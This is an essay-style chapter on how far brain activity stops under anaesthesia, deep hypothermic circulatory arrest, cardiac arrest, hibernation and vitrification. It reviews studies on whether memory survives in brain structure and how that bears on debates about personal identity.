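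## How far brain activity stops under anaesthesia, deep cooling and cardiac arrest

The meditators' brains stayed active whether or not their experience stopped. Anaesthetic drugs, deep cooling and a stopped heart can suppress brain activity much further, and Solé's claim that a new mind wakes after profound hypothermia relies on cases in which nobody could detect any. How close the brain comes to a complete stop depends on the cause, and how well we can measure this depends on the instruments.

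### The anaesthetised brain

Doctors usually judge that a patient was unconscious if she didn't respond and later remembers nothing. Sleigh, Warnaby and Tracey, in *General anaesthesia as fragmentation of selfhood*, think both signs are unreliable. Many patients may stop responding while they still have some sense of existing, and the drugs are very effective at preventing memories from forming.

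As the anaesthetic dose rises, some connections in the brain fail before others. At modest doses, activity at the front of the brain stops rising and falling in step with activity at the back, at about the time the patient stops following instructions. Regions at the back stay connected with one another at much higher doses. A few studies suggest that these connections fail only at burst suppression, when the EEG alternates between bursts of activity and flat stretches. Sleigh and colleagues compare the remaining activity to a "pilot light" and suggest that it may be a marker of the most basic sense of self, a feeling of existing without any particular perception.

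This is speculative. The same region stays active in deep sleep, when people often report no experience, and Sleigh and colleagues themselves suggest that it may help to regulate the body's use of energy. They quote a patient who became aware before they could see, hear or feel anything, and who found the darkness and silence extremely peaceful. That sounds very like the minimal experience Windt described in sleepers. But the patient was already coming round, so the report is evidence about waking up, not about the deepest anaesthesia.

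### Squeezing a hand

The isolated forearm test, described in *General Anesthesia*, doesn't rely on memory. Many operations require a drug that paralyses the muscles, so a patient who was awake couldn't show it. Before injecting the drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm, which keeps the drug out of her forearm. He can then ask her to squeeze his hand. If she does, she is probably conscious of the world around her, which researchers call connected consciousness.

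Estimates of how often patients respond under anaesthesia vary. In routine practice, about 5% respond just after the anaesthetist puts a breathing tube into the windpipe. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) mentions earlier data in which up to 37% responded after a painful stimulus. In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, 37 of 338 patients aged 18 to 40 (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men.

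*During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (University of Sydney, 2022) reports that none of these patients remembered the commands afterwards, although nearly half of those who responded had signalled that they were in pain. This is hard to reconcile with Sleigh and colleagues' description of typical responders as passive and apparently free of pain.

A patient could squeeze a hand without experiencing anything, much as a sleepwalker may open a door. That explanation is less convincing when the patient answers a question about whether she is in pain. If these patients were conscious, they are the clearest evidence so far that people can have an experience during an apparent gap and forget it completely, which sleep researchers could only raise as a possibility.

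The test doesn't show that anaesthetised patients are conscious throughout their operations. In the study of young adults, the anaesthetists gave the commands before surgery began, when a patient may be only lightly anaesthetised. A patient might therefore be aware for a minute after the tube goes in and still have a two-hour gap in consciousness later. The test also can't detect dreaming or a bare sense of existing, because neither would make a patient squeeze a hand.

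### The order in which abilities return

In *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans*, Mashour, Palanca and colleagues (2021) anaesthetised 30 healthy volunteers for three hours, starting with propofol and continuing with the gas isoflurane at a dose high enough to cause burst suppression. Another 30 volunteers stayed awake, reading or watching television, so that the researchers could allow for improvement through practice.

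When the researchers turned the gas off, a recording told the volunteers every 30 seconds to squeeze their left or right hand. The researchers counted volunteers as conscious again once they had correctly obeyed two sets of commands in a row. The volunteers then took six computer tests and repeated them every half hour for three hours. The tests measured speed of movement, sustained attention, working memory, memory for shapes, matching symbols to digits, and abstract reasoning, which required sorting objects by an unstated rule.

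Mashour and colleagues found that abstract reasoning was one of the least impaired abilities at waking and quickly approached its normal level. They had expected it to return last, because earlier work suggested that the brain recovers from bottom to top and from back to front. Accuracy on the attention and symbol tests improved more gradually. After three hours, the anaesthetised volunteers were about as accurate as those who had stayed awake, but they were still slower on four of the six tests.

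The EEG over the front of the head became more regular under the drugs, but its normal waking irregularity was back during the two minutes before the volunteers obeyed commands. The researchers counted people as conscious only once they obeyed, so the volunteers may have been having experiences for a while before they could show it.

A volunteer who has just obeyed her first command after anaesthesia is still far from her normal mental state, but nobody doubts that she is the same person. Defenders of psychological continuity can say that she kept her memories and character throughout and is only slow to use them.

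### Cooling a brain until the EEG is flat

Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest (DHCA) suppresses brain activity further. McDevitt, Gul and colleagues (2022), in *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest*, reviewed 40 studies covering 3,287 patients and described the usual sequence. As the brain cools, repeating sharp patterns appear among the ordinary rhythms, and the EEG signal weakens. The signal then breaks into bursts separated by flat stretches, which grow longer until no bursts are left, and rewarming reverses the sequence.

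In one of those studies, Stecker and colleagues (2001) used a probe at the back of the nose to record the temperature at each stage in 109 patients. They also stimulated a nerve and watched for the response in the nervous system.

| Event during cooling | Average temperature |
|---|---|
| Repeating patterns appear in the EEG | 29.6 °C |
| Burst suppression begins | 24.4 °C |
| The cortex, the brain's outer layer, stops responding to the nerve signal | 21.4 °C |
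| The EEG goes flat | 17.8 °C |
| The response lower down, around the upper spinal cord, disappears | 17.3 °C |

Patients varied widely around these averages. Only 60% had a flat EEG by the time they had either reached 18 °C or cooled for 30 minutes. The researchers could be sure of a flat EEG only below 12.5 °C or after more than 50 minutes of cooling. McDevitt and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 17% of European centres routinely used an EEG during surgery on the aortic arch. Surgeons who go by temperature alone must sometimes be stopping the circulation while the patient's brain is still producing a signal. Any remaining activity presumably fades as the oxygen runs out, but without an EEG there is no record of when.

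### What a flat trace leaves out

Scalp electrodes mainly register the activity of large groups of cells near the brain's surface, so a flat EEG doesn't rule out activity in small groups of cells or in deep structures such as the hippocampus and the brainstem.

Definitions of a flat EEG also vary. McDevitt and colleagues found that researchers often meant a signal below 2 microvolts for two or three minutes, but the number of electrodes ranged from 2 to 21, and few of the studies cited the published standards. In *Reply to ‘Limitations of neurocentric models for near-death experiences’*, Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025) warn against inferring from a silent EEG that the cortex is inactive, because EEG can't detect activity deep in the brain or pick out fine detail.

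The brain's chemistry also continues. Parissis, Hamid and colleagues (2011) write in *Brief review on systematic hypothermia for the protection of central nervous system* that a resting brain uses about 55% of its energy for its cells' activity and the other 45% to keep them alive. In animals, cooling reduced the brain's total energy use to 50% of normal at 28 °C and 19% at 18 °C. If human brains respond in the same way, a brain at 18 °C uses less than half the energy it normally needs just to keep its cells alive. The cold must therefore slow the cells' maintenance as well as their signalling, but it doesn't stop the maintenance or the need for oxygen.

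Surgeons have limited time even when they cool the brain. At normal temperature, a brain can survive for four or five minutes without blood. At 18 °C, Parissis and colleagues put the limit at about 25 minutes. That is roughly five minutes divided by 0.19, the brain's metabolic rate at 18 °C as a fraction of normal.

### Looking for awareness during circulatory arrest

Doctors have generally assumed that patients experience nothing during DHCA. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ross, Jan and colleagues, 2025) was a first attempt to test this during the operations. The researchers recruited 36 patients, whose lowest temperature averaged 19.7 °C. Starting five minutes after the circulation stopped, headphones played the words "apple, pear, banana" every five minutes while a tablet displayed a picture. The researchers also stuck a strip of EEG electrodes across each patient's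 forehead.

The study was meant to check whether such a test was feasible, and the equipment often failed. The tablet worked in 29 operations, but the EEG produced usable recordings in only 9. Eight of those nine patients had a flat EEG in the five minutes before circulation stopped, and the other had theta waves, which are slow. During the arrest, three of the nine had delta waves, the even slower waves that dominate deep sleep. When blood began to flow again, all nine recordings were flat.

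The delta waves that Ross and colleagues treat as a possible sign of consciousness are weak evidence for it, because such waves are most common in the stage of sleep from which people are most likely to report nothing. Their timing is also strange, because a cold brain that is running out of oxygen should become less active. All three patients had flat recordings while cold blood was still reaching their brains, then produced waves after the supply stopped, then went flat again when it resumed. The waves may have come from something in the operating theatre, such as movement of the patient's head, and forehead recordings are noisy enough to make a suppressed EEG hard to recognise. Even if the waves did come from the brain, they would show only that its activity had not stopped during the arrest.

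Researchers interviewed 35 of the patients, typically six days after surgery. None remembered the picture or the words. Three had other memories:

- One remembered a conversation with God about whether to go to the good place or the bad place.
- One recalled Australian voices shouting, and a nurse who tried three times to take blood after the operation. The nurse said that she had not.
- One described people endlessly repeating themselves, much laughter and rooms that kept changing, and pointed to the area outside the intensive care room.

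At least two of these memories seem to be of intensive care, where confusion is common. Ross and colleagues accept that it is inherently hard to tell whether such experiences occur before, during or after the arrest. None of the three patients had a usable EEG, so nobody can match the memories to brain activity.

### Guessing apple, pear and banana

Ross and colleagues also asked the patients to think about the time when they were unconscious and name the first three fruits that came to mind. Three of the 35 named apple, pear and banana. The researchers suggest that these patients may have learned the words without being aware of it, but concede that the patients may just have named three common fruits.

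When psychologists asked people in London to list fruits, the four most frequent answers were apple, orange, pear and banana. Apple and banana also came top in *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, which is based on 982 people. Most of the patients in the cooling study had their operations at a British hospital.

Nobody knows exactly what share of people would name these three fruits first if they had heard nothing. But if that share is $p$, the chance that at least three of 35 people would do so is

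$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{35}{k} p^k (1-p)^{35-k}.$$

| Share who would name these three anyway | Expected number among 35 | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 120 (a random choice from ten fruits) | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.8 | 25% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.5 | 69% |
| 1 in 4 (a random choice from apple, orange, pear and banana) | 8.8 | over 99% |

The result isn't surprising, because people name some fruits much more often than others. If even one person in twenty would name these three anyway, a result like this would turn up by luck in a quarter of such studies. The researchers could solve the problem by giving each patient a different random list of unusual words and checking whether patients favour their own list over the others.

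### What patients lose

Even if patients experience nothing during the arrest, they may lose some of their memory and other abilities. This matters most to people who think that a mind survives through its memory and character. In the largest trial, *Cognitive Effects of Body Temperature During Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Trial (GOT ICE)*, Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 282 patients to one of three temperature ranges: 20 °C or below, 20.1 to 24 °C, or 24.1 to 28 °C. The trial is less relevant than its name suggests because surgeons kept pumping blood into the arteries that supply the brain while the circulation to the rest of the body was off.

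Four weeks after surgery, 251 patients repeated the cognitive tests. The average change in overall score was 0.05 in the coldest group, 0.004 in the middle group and −0.01 in the warmest, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Cognitive Effects During Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*. Differences between individual patients were far larger, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The coldest group retained verbal memory better than the warmest. Brain scans showed less grey matter, a thinner cortex and weaker connections between regions after surgery, whatever the temperature.

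Some patients can get worse even when the average change is close to zero. *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* (2024), by the same team, covers 170 of these patients whose circulation had stopped for less than 20 minutes. About 40% had declined by at least one standard deviation in at least one of five areas of cognition, and the proportion was similar at all three temperatures. This threshold is easy to meet, since a person who takes five tests twice may do noticeably worse on one just because of a bad day. All the patients also had major surgery, so the trial can't separate the effects of the arrest from those of the rest of the operation.

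*Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* compares patients who had aortic surgery with DHCA to patients whose surgery didn't require it. Afterwards, 11 of the 29 DHCA patients (38%) had cognitive deficits, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The length of the arrest made no difference to how often deficits occurred. With so few patients, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the arrest, but probably not a large one.

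When surgeons rely on cold alone and don't supply the brain with blood, Parissis and colleagues consider about 30 minutes of circulatory arrest acceptable. They say the great majority of patients are unharmed by 30 minutes at 18 °C if the EEG is flat before the arrest begins. Up to a quarter of patients who undergo hypothermic arrest have temporary problems, from mild confusion to severe agitation, and up to 10% have a stroke, often because debris or a gas bubble blocks an artery. McDevitt and colleagues report that in most of the few studies that followed children for years, a longer period of flat EEG was associated with poorer development. Longer flat periods also tend to occur in longer and more difficult operations, so the flat EEG itself may not be the cause.

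None of these losses comes close to erasing a person. Doctors find partial deficits, many of them temporary. If memories needed neurons to fire constantly, patients would lose all their memories.

### When the heart stops without warning

In DHCA, cooling stops brain activity before surgeons cut off the blood supply, whereas in an ordinary cardiac arrest the brain is still warm and active when its supply fails. *Near death experience during cardiac arrest and consciousness beyond the brain* (2025) calls an adequate supply of oxygen and glucose a "background condition" for the large-scale brain activity that consciousness needs. A person usually faints within seconds of losing that supply, and the EEG generally goes flat in well under a minute.

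Chest compressions during cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) push some blood to the brain, occasionally enough to wake the patient. *Analgesic Use in Patients during Cardio-Pulmonary Resuscitation* describes people who open their eyes, groan or struggle during compressions and lose these signs when the compressions stop.

*AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023) reports AWARE II, the largest study of awareness during CPR, which followed 567 patients whose hearts stopped in 25 hospitals. The study used the same headphones, tablet and three fruits that Ross and colleagues later used in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest (DHCA). According to PsyPost's *The brain can exhibit signs of consciousness long after the heart stops*, doctors restored circulation in 213 patients, and 53 lived to leave hospital. Researchers interviewed 28 of the survivors.

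Eleven of those 28 (39%) reported memories or perceptions that suggested consciousness. That is 2% of all the patients, but nobody can know what the other 539 would have reported. Six of the 28 described what the researchers call a recalled experience of death, usually called a near-death experience. Three had dream-like experiences, two remembered coming round during CPR, and two remembered coming round afterwards. Some patients must have had more than one kind of experience, since these figures add up to 13 rather than 11. Nobody identified the picture, and one person identified the fruits.

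Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring awareness in cardiac arrest studies*, object that the fruits are too easy to guess, so one correct answer could be luck. They add that the experiences could have occurred before the arrest or during recovery. A person can't tell from a memory of floating above the bed when it formed, and it could have formed in the minute when her brain was regaining its blood supply.

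### Brain waves during resuscitation

AWARE II also recorded EEGs during CPR. NYU Langone, Parnia's hospital, reports that only 85 of the 567 patients were monitored this way, and 53 had readable recordings. These 53 are not the same group as the 53 who survived. Parnia and colleagues found rhythms they consider compatible with consciousness as late as 35 to 60 minutes into CPR, even though patients' brain oxygen readings averaged only 43%, against a normal range of about 60 to 80%.

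Huppert, Roellke and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship between cortical electrical responsiveness and changes in regional cerebral oxygenation*, give a fuller account of what seem to be the same recordings. Suppression was the most common pattern, at 47%. Another 40% were near-normal rhythms (22% delta, 12% theta and 6% the faster alpha), and 13% were abnormal activity. Alpha appeared only when the oxygen reading was above 40%, and only within the first 35 minutes of CPR. Patients with alpha activity were more likely to regain a heartbeat, though the estimate of how much more likely is very imprecise.

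This suggests that CPR can sometimes restart a suppressed cortex. These patients received chest compressions throughout, so it isn't evidence of activity in a brain with no blood flow. Roberti, Chiarini and colleagues (2023) note in *Electroencephalographic monitoring of brain activity during cardiac arrest* that doctors still lack a good clinical measure of the brain's blood supply during CPR.

Parnia and colleagues suggest that the rhythms may be a marker of lucid experience. Greyson and van Lommel (2024), in *AWAreness during REsuscitation and EEG activity*, reply that no patient had both a suggestive EEG and a reported experience. They also doubt that the researchers could separate brain signals from those produced by muscles, compressions and electric shocks. Their conclusion that the EEG activity isn't a marker of conscious experience doesn't follow, because only two of the 28 people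 interviewed had any EEG data, and neither reported a memory. Two patients are far too few to reveal a link between brain waves and experience, or to rule one out.

### Surges in the dying brain

Other researchers have recorded bursts of organised activity in brains that have permanently lost their blood supply. In 2013, Borjigin and colleagues reported a surge of fast, highly synchronised gamma waves in rats within 30 seconds of cardiac arrest. In 2023, Xu and colleagues, including Borjigin, found a similar surge in two of four comatose patients after doctors withdrew their ventilators. *Lapses of the Heart* gives one reason why this is possible. For a while after an arrest, some areas of the brain may have no blood flow while others have a little, or even more than usual, so small regions can keep working.

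Parnia and colleagues cite such surges to support the idea that dying people may be lucid, and they have suggested that severe lack of oxygen activates normally dormant pathways. In *Reply to ‘Recalled experiences of death’*, Fritz, Martial and colleagues answer that nobody has shown, in humans or animals, that these pathways exist. They prefer explanations that use known mechanisms. Neurons that run short of energy can become briefly overexcitable, and their signalling chemicals go out of balance, which Fritz and colleagues think could produce vivid experiences. The two sides therefore disagree more about what causes dying people's experiences than about whether they have them.

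The surges don't show whether the patients were experiencing anything. The patients died, so nobody could ask them, and fast synchronised waves also occur in seizures, when people are often unconscious. If the surges do involve experience, the gap in a resuscitated patient's experience begins somewhat after she collapses. She would still have a gap unless the activity continued until her circulation returned, which none of these recordings shows.

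Van Lommel and others go further and conclude that consciousness may not need a working brain. Martial and colleagues reply that no study has yet given strong evidence of perceptions that ordinary brain processes couldn't explain. But they think some patients may perceive their surroundings, as patients do when they squeeze a hand under anaesthesia. This is the simpler explanation when a patient correctly reports what a doctor said during her resuscitation, especially if chest compressions were keeping part of her brain supplied with blood.

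### Why these patients are not dead

Fritz and colleagues reject the common claim that a resuscitated patient "died" for ten minutes, and some doctors' use of "clinical death" for cardiac arrest, because long-standing medical and legal standards define death as the irreversible end of all brain function. Some countries, including the United States, also legally recognise the irreversible end of circulation and breathing as death. A patient in DHCA meets neither standard, even if she has no heartbeat, no breath and a flat EEG, because her surgeons can restart all of these and intend to.

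This makes calling someone dead partly a claim about the future. In AWARE II, 213 of the 567 patients regained circulation. Ten minutes into their arrests, a patient who would regain it and one who would not might have been in much the same physical state. The second patient, like Gilmore's doomed tardigrade, had no prospect of recovery but was not obviously dead yet. A doctor can therefore tell a cooled patient's family that the patient isn't dead without having settled whether her mind exists while she is cold.

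## Whether memory is kept in structure when activity stops

Patients wake from deep cooling with their memories, but that may be because some of their neurons stayed active, which a flat EEG can't rule out. Researchers can stop activity more completely in animals and in pieces of brain tissue.

### Two ways to keep a memory

A woman who learned a song at school can sing it forty years later, so something in her brain must have lasted from the first occasion to the second. Neuroscientists call this trace an engram. On one hypothesis, it is a lasting structure. Learning changes which neurons connect and how strong their connections, called synapses, are, and these changes remain when the neurons are silent. On the other hypothesis, neurons hold a memory by continuing to fire in a certain pattern, so the memory would be lost if the firing stopped.

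Some memories may be kept in structure and others in activity. Someone repeating a phone number to herself while she looks for a pen may well be keeping it in mind through activity. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of methods for storing brains, describes short-term memory as more likely to depend on unstable states of brain cells, and so less likely to survive a stop. The dispute is about long-term memories, which include nearly everything a person knows about her own past.

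Stopping and restarting the brain tests whether a memory depends on continuing activity or is kept in structure, because a complete stop should erase only the first kind. If an animal still remembers after a complete stop, that is strong evidence for structure. Forgetting is weaker evidence for activity, because cold or lack of oxygen might have damaged the structure.

Other experiments already pointed to structure. A drug that temporarily stops cells from making proteins disrupts a new memory if an animal receives it during training or shortly afterwards, but has no effect on recall if given six or more days later (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025, *What are memories made of?*). Researchers have also tagged the neurons that were active while a mouse learned something, then made the mouse recall it by switching those neurons on again with light.

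It is less clear which part of the structure matters. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny outgrowths from a neuron's branches. On mature neurons from the hippocampus, spines disappear in the cold and reappear in the same places after rewarming. Patients keep their memories through deep cooling, so if their spines behave the same way, the spines can't be the only record, and something else must preserve at least their locations.

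### Cooled rats and pigs

According to *Effects of natural deep hypothermia on cognitive abilities in mammals* (Hill, 2026), the first tests of this kind date from the 1950s. Andjus and colleagues cooled rats to a body temperature close to 0 °C, at which the heart and breathing stop, then revived them. They found little sign that the rats had forgotten what they had learned before the cooling.

The timing of the cooling matters. When experimenters cool a rat soon after it has learned something, it often seems to forget it, but it may do better if they cool it again for the test. When it does, at least some of the memory must have survived, and the rat had trouble retrieving it. This is another reason not to treat a failed test as proof that a memory is gone.

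Alam, Bowyer and colleagues (*Learning and memory is preserved after induced asanguineous hyperkalemic hypothermic arrest*, 2002) studied whether cooling could give surgeons time to repair fatal wounds. They cut the main artery in the chests of nine anaesthetised pigs, then pumped a cold, potassium-rich solution into the aorta until each pig's core temperature reached 10 °C. They kept it there for an hour while they repaired the wound. Seven of the nine pigs survived without neurological damage.

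The task was to get food out of colour-coded boxes. Five of the pigs had not learned it before the operation, and the survivors then learned it as well as 15 pigs that had no operation. This shows that their brains still worked, but it doesn't test whether old memories survived. The other four had learned the task beforehand, and all those that the researchers tested afterwards remembered it completely.

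At most four animals therefore bear on the question directly. A pump kept some fluid moving through the pigs' bodies, so their circulation never stopped completely. Their brains were probably close to electrical silence, since all the surgical patients Stecker and colleagues recorded during cooling had flat EEGs below 12.5 °C. A pattern of firing that had to continue without a break is unlikely to have survived that.

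The unimpaired pigs that Solé mentions come from a later experiment by Alam's group, published in 2005. *Profound hypothermia is superior to ultraprofound hypothermia in improving survival* (2006) compared pigs cooled to 15, 10 and 5 °C. Survivors cooled to 15 or 10 °C learned normally, while those cooled to 5 °C recovered more slowly and had impaired cognition. If the activity hypothesis were right, any temperature low enough to silence the brain should have been equally harmful, so damage from the cold explains the difference better.

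### Squirrels after winter

Hibernating mammals cool themselves every year, often to 10 °C or below. EEG recordings then pick up very little brain activity, and important neurons in the hippocampus shrink and lose spines until the animal warms up. Hill counts eight experiments in which hibernators did as well on memory tests after hibernation as before, and five in which they did worse.

Much of the conflicting evidence comes from ground squirrels. Millesi and colleagues, whose work Hill describes, trained European ground squirrels to find their way through a maze of tubes and to push a lever for food. They let half of the animals hibernate and kept the others too warm to do so. Four weeks after hibernation ended, the squirrels that had hibernated did worse on both tasks, but they then relearned them. Squirrels of the same species still recognised individuals they had known before the winter.

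Belding's ground squirrels had a different pattern of loss. After hibernation they could tell the smell of a littermate from that of an unrelated squirrel they had lived with, but they could no longer tell squirrels they had lived with from strangers, which they could do in autumn. In a third species, the golden-mantled ground squirrel, some individuals that had learned to escape quickly from an arena still did so in monthly tests over six months of the hibernation season. The paper focuses on these good performers, and performance varied among the others in the group.

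The newest experiment favours the view that memory is kept. *Memory on ice* (Beauvieux, Werner and colleagues, 2026) tested wild Columbian ground squirrels in Alberta, which hibernate for eight or nine months of the year. Ten squirrels tried to get out of a maze once a day for about ten days, hibernated, and tried again the following year. The researchers compared them with eight squirrels that had never seen the maze.

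| First attempt at the maze | Estimated time to get out |
|---|---|
| Ten squirrels, before hibernation | 243 seconds |
| The same ten, after hibernation | 17 seconds |
| Eight squirrels new to the maze, tested in the second year | 736 seconds |

The fairest comparison is between the ten squirrels' own first attempts before and after the winter, because the two groups of beginners differed threefold. By that comparison, the squirrels were about 14 times faster after the winter. They also took a more direct route, but they didn't clearly make fewer wrong turns on the first attempt than a year earlier. Part of what they remembered may have been that the box had a way out and nothing bad happened in it, which is still a memory, though less detailed than a map of the maze.

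Several things could explain why other hibernators forget. The studies Hill reviews all used different methods, and some kinds of memory may be more fragile than others. Ordinary forgetting over a long winter also plays a part. Beauvieux and colleagues mention that in grey mouse lemurs, females that hibernated and males that didn't both forgot. Ordinary forgetting can't fully explain the memory loss in European ground squirrels, though, because Millesi and colleagues compared them with a group that stayed warm.

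Hibernation doesn't stop the brain completely, either. The animals use oxygen steadily, and the Columbian ground squirrels spend perhaps up to four weeks of the nine-month hibernation out of torpor. If memories need activity, these warm spells might refresh them, but the memories would still have to last through the cold spells in between, when there is hardly any activity to maintain them.

### Mouse brain tissue turned to glass

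Vitrification is a much more severe test, because at low enough temperatures even the molecules stop moving around. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, tried it on slices of mouse brain about a third of a millimetre thick. The slices included the hippocampus. The procedure had five steps:

1. Soak the slice in increasingly strong antifreeze while lowering the temperature to −10 °C. The antifreeze replaces much of the water, so that ice can't form.
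2. Place the slice on a copper cylinder that liquid nitrogen has cooled to −196 °C. The slice cools at an estimated 130 °C per second and sets as a glass.
3. Store it for between ten minutes and seven days, first in liquid nitrogen and then in a freezer at −150 °C.
4. Rewarm it at an estimated 80 °C per second, before crystals have time to grow.
5. Wash the antifreeze out gradually, so that the cells don't swell and burst.

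Afterward, the neurons fired again and passed signals across their synapses. Signals also arose spontaneously, as often as in untreated slices. Under an electron microscope, the tissue showed some swelling at first, but slices that had recovered for a few hours looked like untreated ones.

The researchers also tested long-term potentiation (LTP), in which a burst of rapid signals strengthens a synapse for an hour or more. Most neuroscientists think LTP is an important part of learning. The table gives the response's strength about an hour after the burst, as a percentage of its strength before.

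| Measurement | Untreated slices | Vitrified slices | Slices from a brain vitrified whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen use at rest (picomoles per minute) | 173 | 131 | 138 |
| LTP in the region called CA1 | 158% | 138% | Not reported |
| LTP in the dentate gyrus, where signals enter the hippocampus | 125% | 148% | 125% |

Oxygen use was about a quarter lower after vitrification. It fell nearly as much in slices soaked in antifreeze but never vitrified, so the chemicals seem to have caused most of the harm. The weaker LTP in CA1 might be a chance result, but with only eight untreated slices and seven vitrified ones, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. Neurons in CA1 also needed more current to fire. The stronger LTP in the dentate gyrus isn't necessarily an improvement, since it is also a departure from normal.

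Nobody knows how long the recovery would have lasted, because brain slices deteriorate after 10 to 15 hours in the laboratory. The abstract of the 2025 preprint, which the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) reposted, described the recovery as "near-physiological". The journal abstract calls it "short-term recovery", which is more careful because the experiment covered only hours. The body of the article still uses the earlier phrase.

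An intact brain is harder to vitrify than a slice because the antifreeze has to enter through the blood vessels, and the barrier between the blood and the brain lets water out faster than it lets antifreeze in. When German and colleagues raised the concentration gradually, the brains shrank to about 45% of their normal mass and gave no response. Alternating full-strength antifreeze with a weaker solution worked better, leaving the brains at about 70% of normal mass. The team stored these brains inside the skull at −140 °C for one to eight days.

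German and colleagues got tissue they could test from only one attempt in three. They left the other brains out of the analysis because either the fluid hadn't reached the brain properly or there was no electrical activity. Their figures for whole brains therefore describe only the successes, as they acknowledge. Even in these cases, they removed the brain after rewarming and tested slices cut from it.

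German and colleagues did not revive an animal, restart a whole brain, or test a memory. LTP shows that synapses can still change, which a brain needs for learning something new, but it doesn't show that they kept the particular strengths that held what the mouse already knew. The researchers also found a normal balance between excitatory and inhibitory signals, and suggest that vitrification probably doesn't distort the strengths of synapses. That is encouraging, but the balance can be normal on average even if thousands of individual connections have the wrong strength.

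The result is more useful for a different question, whether activity has to come from earlier activity. No neurons were firing in the vitrified tissue, and no molecules were moving in a way that could have carried a pattern across the gap. The tissue still started signalling again once it was warm and the antifreeze was gone. If the same were true of a whole human brain, a defender of Duncan's view could say that the patient had kept her capacity for consciousness, provided that washing out the antifreeze doesn't count as a repair. But this tissue was only a slice of mouse brain, and German told BBC Science Focus that the study was "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis".

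The closest thing to a memory test in a vitrified animal is an experiment on nematode worms. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes how worms learned a behaviour, were vitrified and still showed it after revival. One of that paper's authors carried out the experiment, and nobody has independently replicated it. The result shows that memory can survive vitrification in a very simple nervous system, with about 300 neurons compared with roughly 86 billion in a person.

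### Pig brains four hours after death

Structure can also survive an unplanned stop in brain activity. *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours. The researchers connected each brain to a pump that circulated a warm, oxygen-carrying fluid without blood cells through its vessels for six hours.

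Blood vessels responded to drugs again, and cells used oxygen and sugar. Fewer cells died than in untreated brains. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* adds that the evidence of working synapses came from a few neurons that the researchers tested outside the brain. The intact brains never produced organised electrical activity across their surface. According to Medical Xpress (2019), the researchers had anaesthetics and cooling ready to stop such activity if it appeared, because everyone had agreed not to go further without ethical standards and oversight.

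*The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* takes the lack of global activity to rule out consciousness. That is a sensible conclusion, though the recordings show only that the kind of activity most scientists associate with consciousness was missing. A later experiment got further in restoring electrical activity. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* reports that researchers supplied pig brains with a fluid based on whole blood at 37 °C, in some cases with a liver in the same circuit, and that the liver helped protect both the neurons and electrical activity in the cortex.

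Neither experiment could have tested memory, because the brains had no bodies with which to show what they remembered. But the experiments do show that brain cells can resume some of their work long after the few minutes that doctors usually allow at normal temperature. Some of the structure that might hold a person's memories could therefore still exist when a doctor has good reason to stop resuscitation.

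### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists about where memories are stored. Thirty-three had published on engrams or related topics, and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Most, 70.5%, agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in finer molecular details.

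Fewer respondents accepted what seems to follow, that scientists could in principle read at least one specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of an entire brain that included its molecules. On this question, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. Respondents most often chose recordings of changing brain activity (46.5%) as the extra information scientists might need.

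These answers are compatible. A record's grooves store music, but someone who had never seen a record player might not be able to work out the tune from a photograph of them. Similarly, a neuroscientist could think that the brain's structure stores a memory but that nobody could read it without knowing how the neurons behave when active. Restarting the original brain avoids this problem because nobody outside the brain has to decode its structure.

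The survey also asked about a brain that had been chemically fixed in place before cold storage, assuming that the procedure worked perfectly. The median estimate of the chance that it would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories was 41%. Answers clustered around 10% and around 75%, with few near the median. The median was 30% among respondents who had published on engrams and 50% in the conference group, a difference that could be due to chance.

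The sample may not represent neuroscientists in general. Only 12.1% of the engram researchers and 7.3% of the others replied, although they were offered \$75 and \$20 respectively for finishing. The invitation mentioned only a survey about the neuroscience of memory, so people were less likely to reply because of an interest in preserving brains. In written comments, some who had agreed that synapses hold memories added that it could "go either way". The majority view supports Merkle's information-theoretic criterion of death, which depends on whether a brain's structure contains its owner's memory and personality, but it doesn't settle the question.

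The animal experiments are better evidence than the opinions. Together with the patients who remember their lives after deep cooling, they make it very likely that long-term memory doesn't need continuous brain activity. It is still uncertain how much of the brain's fine structure has to survive, and whether vitrification preserves that much.

### What a memory test can't show

Someone could, in principle, have replaced one of Alam's trained pigs with an exact duplicate made of different matter while the pig was cold. After rewarming, the duplicate would have gone to the right box and taken out the food, and it would have passed any other memory test too. Passing such a test therefore shows that the animal's brain has the structure that learning produced, but not that the subject who learned the task is the one who now remembers it.

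Anyone in the operating theatre could have confirmed that it was the same pig throughout, but this evidence comes from watching the body and would be just as good if the pig had forgotten everything. It satisfies an animalist but doesn't answer Solé, because his view, like his opponents' views, predicts that whoever wakes will pass every memory test.

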